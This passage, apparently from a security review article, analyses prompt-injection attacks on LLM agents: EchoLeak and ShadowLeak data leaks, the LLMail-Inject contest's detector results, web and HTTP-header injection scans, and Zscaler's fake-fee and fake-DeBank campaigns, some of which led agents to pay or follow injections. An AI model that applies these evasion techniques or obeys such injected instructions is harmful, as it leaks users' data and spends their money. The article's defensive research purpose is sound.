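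Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the leak took place in a controlled demonstration and that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. A victim might not have noticed an attack, since the only visible sign was a broken image, but Microsoft runs the service and was better placed to look for traces. The demonstration showed that the attack could work but didn't measure how often it would succeed.

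### Flaws in other products

Researchers have demonstrated similar leaks elsewhere. Kale and Vishwanath list a 2024 case in which a message in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant leak content from private channels, and a 2025 case in which a public comment on the code-sharing site GitHub made an agent publish private data.

ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions could make the tool send inbox data to an attacker. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network might not have recorded the transfer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, less than two months after learning of it, and there is no public evidence of victims.

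Agents that browse the web can also get around the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995 to stop one website from reading another's data. An agent that works across several sites can read them all, so an injection on one page may use it to fetch data from another. University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 and found that this was possible in four, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). This flaw too has been demonstrated but has no known victims.

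### The LLMail-Inject contest

EchoLeak was one attack on one classifier, while *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences in a public contest built around a simulated email assistant. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, each meant to make the assistant send a message its user had not requested. In the hardest task, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

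The assistant ran on Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft, or on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers tested five defences:

- Prompt Shield, a text classifier that Microsoft uses in production
- TaskTracker, which reads changes in a model's internal state
- a language model that judged whether an email contained an injection
- spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the assistant can tell it apart, but does not detect attacks
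- all four together

The organisers set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of benign items, which included 300 synthetic emails. Participants knew which defence they faced and how it worked. They could try as often as they liked and learned which stages of each attack had succeeded, but could not see the assistant's reply.

The first column of results below shows the share of teams that eventually succeeded at the profit-forecast task against GPT-4o-mini. The second shows the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success, across all tasks and both models. The last two columns come from a later test, in which Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase and 3,688 second-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool.

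| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts before success | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, original version | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 99.8% (detectors only) | – |

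The production classifier was the weakest detector on every measure. Many successful attacks read like ordinary work email, which is also how EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier. An updated version of Prompt Shield caught only 48.7% of the second-phase attacks. TaskTracker improved much more with a newer model, Phi-4, and caught 99.8% of them.

Some successful attacks were not well disguised. The top teams often used special markers that imitate the structure of a conversation. A program can find and remove these markers, and the organisers began doing so in the second phase.

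To succeed, an attacker had to get an email past the detector and also get the assistant to make exactly the tool call the attacker wanted. In the first phase, the assistant made that call for about 24,400 of 371,000 submissions. The detectors flagged about 21,400 of these, leaving 3,000 complete successes, or less than 1% of all submissions.

Flagged emails triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between evading the detector and controlling the assistant. AutoDojo's attacker faced a similar trade-off when it could see PIGuard's scores. But some of the unflagged emails may have been test messages with no real attack, which would exaggerate the difference between the two rates.

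### How much the combined defences helped

Combining the defences cut the share of successful teams to 16.6%, about half the rate for the judge alone. Repeated attempts help explain how these teams succeeded even though the combined detectors caught 99.8% of recorded attacks. If each working attack has a 0.2% chance of evading detection, a team that writes 500 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. The real chance is probably lower, because teams tend to submit variations on the same idea.

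In the second phase, no submission defeated the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. By then the organisers had updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge, added warnings to the assistant's instructions, and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear which ones mattered. The second phase also used only the two simpler email settings, in which the assistant always read the attacker's message.

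Most of the added protection in the first phase came from the judge. The classifier and judge alone caught 99.6% of recorded attacks, while the classifier and two versions of TaskTracker together caught 95.6%. However, running a language model on every email takes much more computation than running a small classifier. The judge raised no false alarms in the rerun, but the emails were synthetic, and real inboxes probably contain a wider range of legitimate instructions.

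The contest attacks also worked on models they were not written for. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them unchanged, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. On earlier agent benchmarks, which mostly reuse fixed templates, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. A model can therefore resist almost every attack in a standard benchmark and still follow injections written by people.

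Newer models did better, though against a weaker test. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new injections based on techniques from the contest, but did not revise the ones that failed. Of these 500, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. All these attacks aimed only to send an unauthorised email, so the success rates may not apply to other kinds of harm.

### Injections on the open web

The injections researchers find on real websites are much simpler than the best contest entries. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 of them in web pages and server responses, and 54 templates accounted for 95%. Injections from the same template differed by only a few words. About 99% were direct instructions for the model to abandon its task.

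More than half of the injections tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by asking for random or useless output. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors. Only 13 tried to steal data. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections found in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which means many were protests or defences against AI crawlers.

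About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, for example because they were in page comments or in text the same colour as the background. A detector that reads the page's code can still find them. Hidden instructions may be easier to detect than visible ones, since ordinary pages have little reason to contain them. An attacker might fool a detector more easily with visible text worded like the rest of the page.

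Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received only the page's plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its full code. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks more like normal content. The lower rate also partly reflects failed runs, because 20% of the runs with full code ended in errors, mainly because the pages were too long for some models. The models had no tools in these tests, so the results do not show how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

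A more recent scan covered HTTP headers, lines of information that a server sends with each page but browsers do not display. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) reports on the scan, in which the security company Signals Corps examined 217 million responses from September 2026. Headers from 7,959 sites contained text addressed to AI systems, but nearly all just pointed to another resource, such as a guide to the site for AI agents. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, 22 of them pranks, and the wording was plain.

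Signals Corps also tested three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent, using headers it wrote itself. By default, the models detected the instructions in the headers but did not follow them. When the user told the agent to follow the site's directions, it followed the instructions in 7 of 9 runs. This small test is consistent with the laboratory finding that open requests make injections harder to stop.

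Google researchers also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to deter agents and helpful guidance, along with some malicious text. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes them as saying that they saw few advanced attacks and concluding that attackers had not yet applied published research at scale. But according to Khodayari and colleagues, Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

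### Why scans find crude attacks

Almost all (99%) of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed told a model to ignore its instructions. This is unsurprising, because many of the phrases they searched for were variations on that command, and a scan can only count the injections that its search method can detect.

Suppose the web contained 1,000 crude injections and 1,000 disguised ones, and a scan detected 90% of the crude ones and 1% of the disguised ones. It would find 900 crude injections and 10 disguised ones. About 99% of the injections it found would be crude, although half of all the injections were disguised.

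Google's scan had a similar limit. It searched for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives, SecurityWeek reports. This review could not recover injections that the first search had missed. The scan also covered mainly static sites such as blogs and forums and left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

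Looser searches produce more false alarms. Fewer than half of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were real injections, even though they searched for specific phrases. The rest included tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection. Andrews estimates that a detector checking only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 sites, about 30 times the number that sent injection attempts.

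A site can also show an injection only to agents. In the Signals Corps scan, 139 sites reported whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 reported that they had. Some sites therefore already distinguish AI bots from other visitors, as they would need to do, though this does not mean they served different content. An archive that visits as an ordinary crawler could miss an injection aimed at one company's agent. These scans also do not cover private email and shared files, which EchoLeak exploited.

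The scans show that crude injections exist and that many persist. Two thirds of the archived pages already contained one a year earlier. The scans provide almost no evidence about how common disguised injections are. Andrews recommends monitoring what an agent does after it reads a page, which could reveal attacks whose wording scans would not recognise.

### Two campaigns against agents

Some attackers have made their requests look more ordinary. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns from 2026. In the first, the attackers pushed a fake software documentation site up the search results. They claimed on the page that agents needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and presented the payment as a routine step. They repeated this in hidden text and in structured data, the machine-readable labels that help search engines interpret a page.

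Zscaler, a security company, tested the site on an agent that could make simulated payments without a spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of 26 models: two versions of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The fake fee works by seeming to be part of the user's task, but a detector could still have noticed the hidden text.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Its hidden text was cruder. It used a common phrase for overriding instructions and told models to rank the fake site first. Two of the 26 models judged the fake site to be genuine when they had no real site to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler supplied the real one. The fake page's text was the same in both cases, so the extra evidence came from outside the page.

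Both campaigns were real attempts, but Zscaler does not identify any agent that lost money to them. The wallet in the first campaign had received payments, but they were larger than the fee on the site, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The attackers also asked human visitors to pay, so even a payment that matched the fee could have come from a person.

### Developers' own figures

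Developers can test their complete products, including safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic has published the most detailed results of this kind. In 2025, attacks on its browser extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to Andrews. The table shows later results for Claude models, taken from VentureBeat and The Decoder.

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
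|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, controlling a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

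The same model can be very safe in one setting and easy to attack in another. An attacker's success also depends on the number of attempts, but the success rate for a single attempt doesn't reliably predict the rate after many. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed more than 99% of the time within 24 attempts. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some cases resisted repeated attacks.

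Developers also count successes in different ways. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. It reported the share of all attempts that succeeded, so an attacker who succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 1% success rate, even though one success may be all the attacker needs.

More recent results are better. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. If that benchmark is the Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts, Mythos 5.1's attack success rate should be below Opus 5's 2.0%.

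OpenAI and Google have been more cautious in public. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that developers cannot solve the problem once and move on. Shi and colleagues' detailed Gemini results cover versions 1.5 and 2.0, which are too old to show how Gemini 4 would perform.

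An outside benchmark suggests that even a very resistant model may fail on unfamiliar tasks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with a detector, says this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but a successful attack on a realistic task would still show that a model can be vulnerable even if no attacks succeeded against it on other benchmarks.

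These overall rates are more useful to a customer than a detector's miss rate, because an injection that the agent ignores does no harm. But they do not measure how well the product handles disguised injections. A 2% success rate could mean that every type of injection works occasionally, or that crude ones always fail and a few convincing ones usually work. To distinguish these cases, developers would need to report separate results for injections that closely resemble ordinary content, including how often the detector flagged them and how often the agent followed them.
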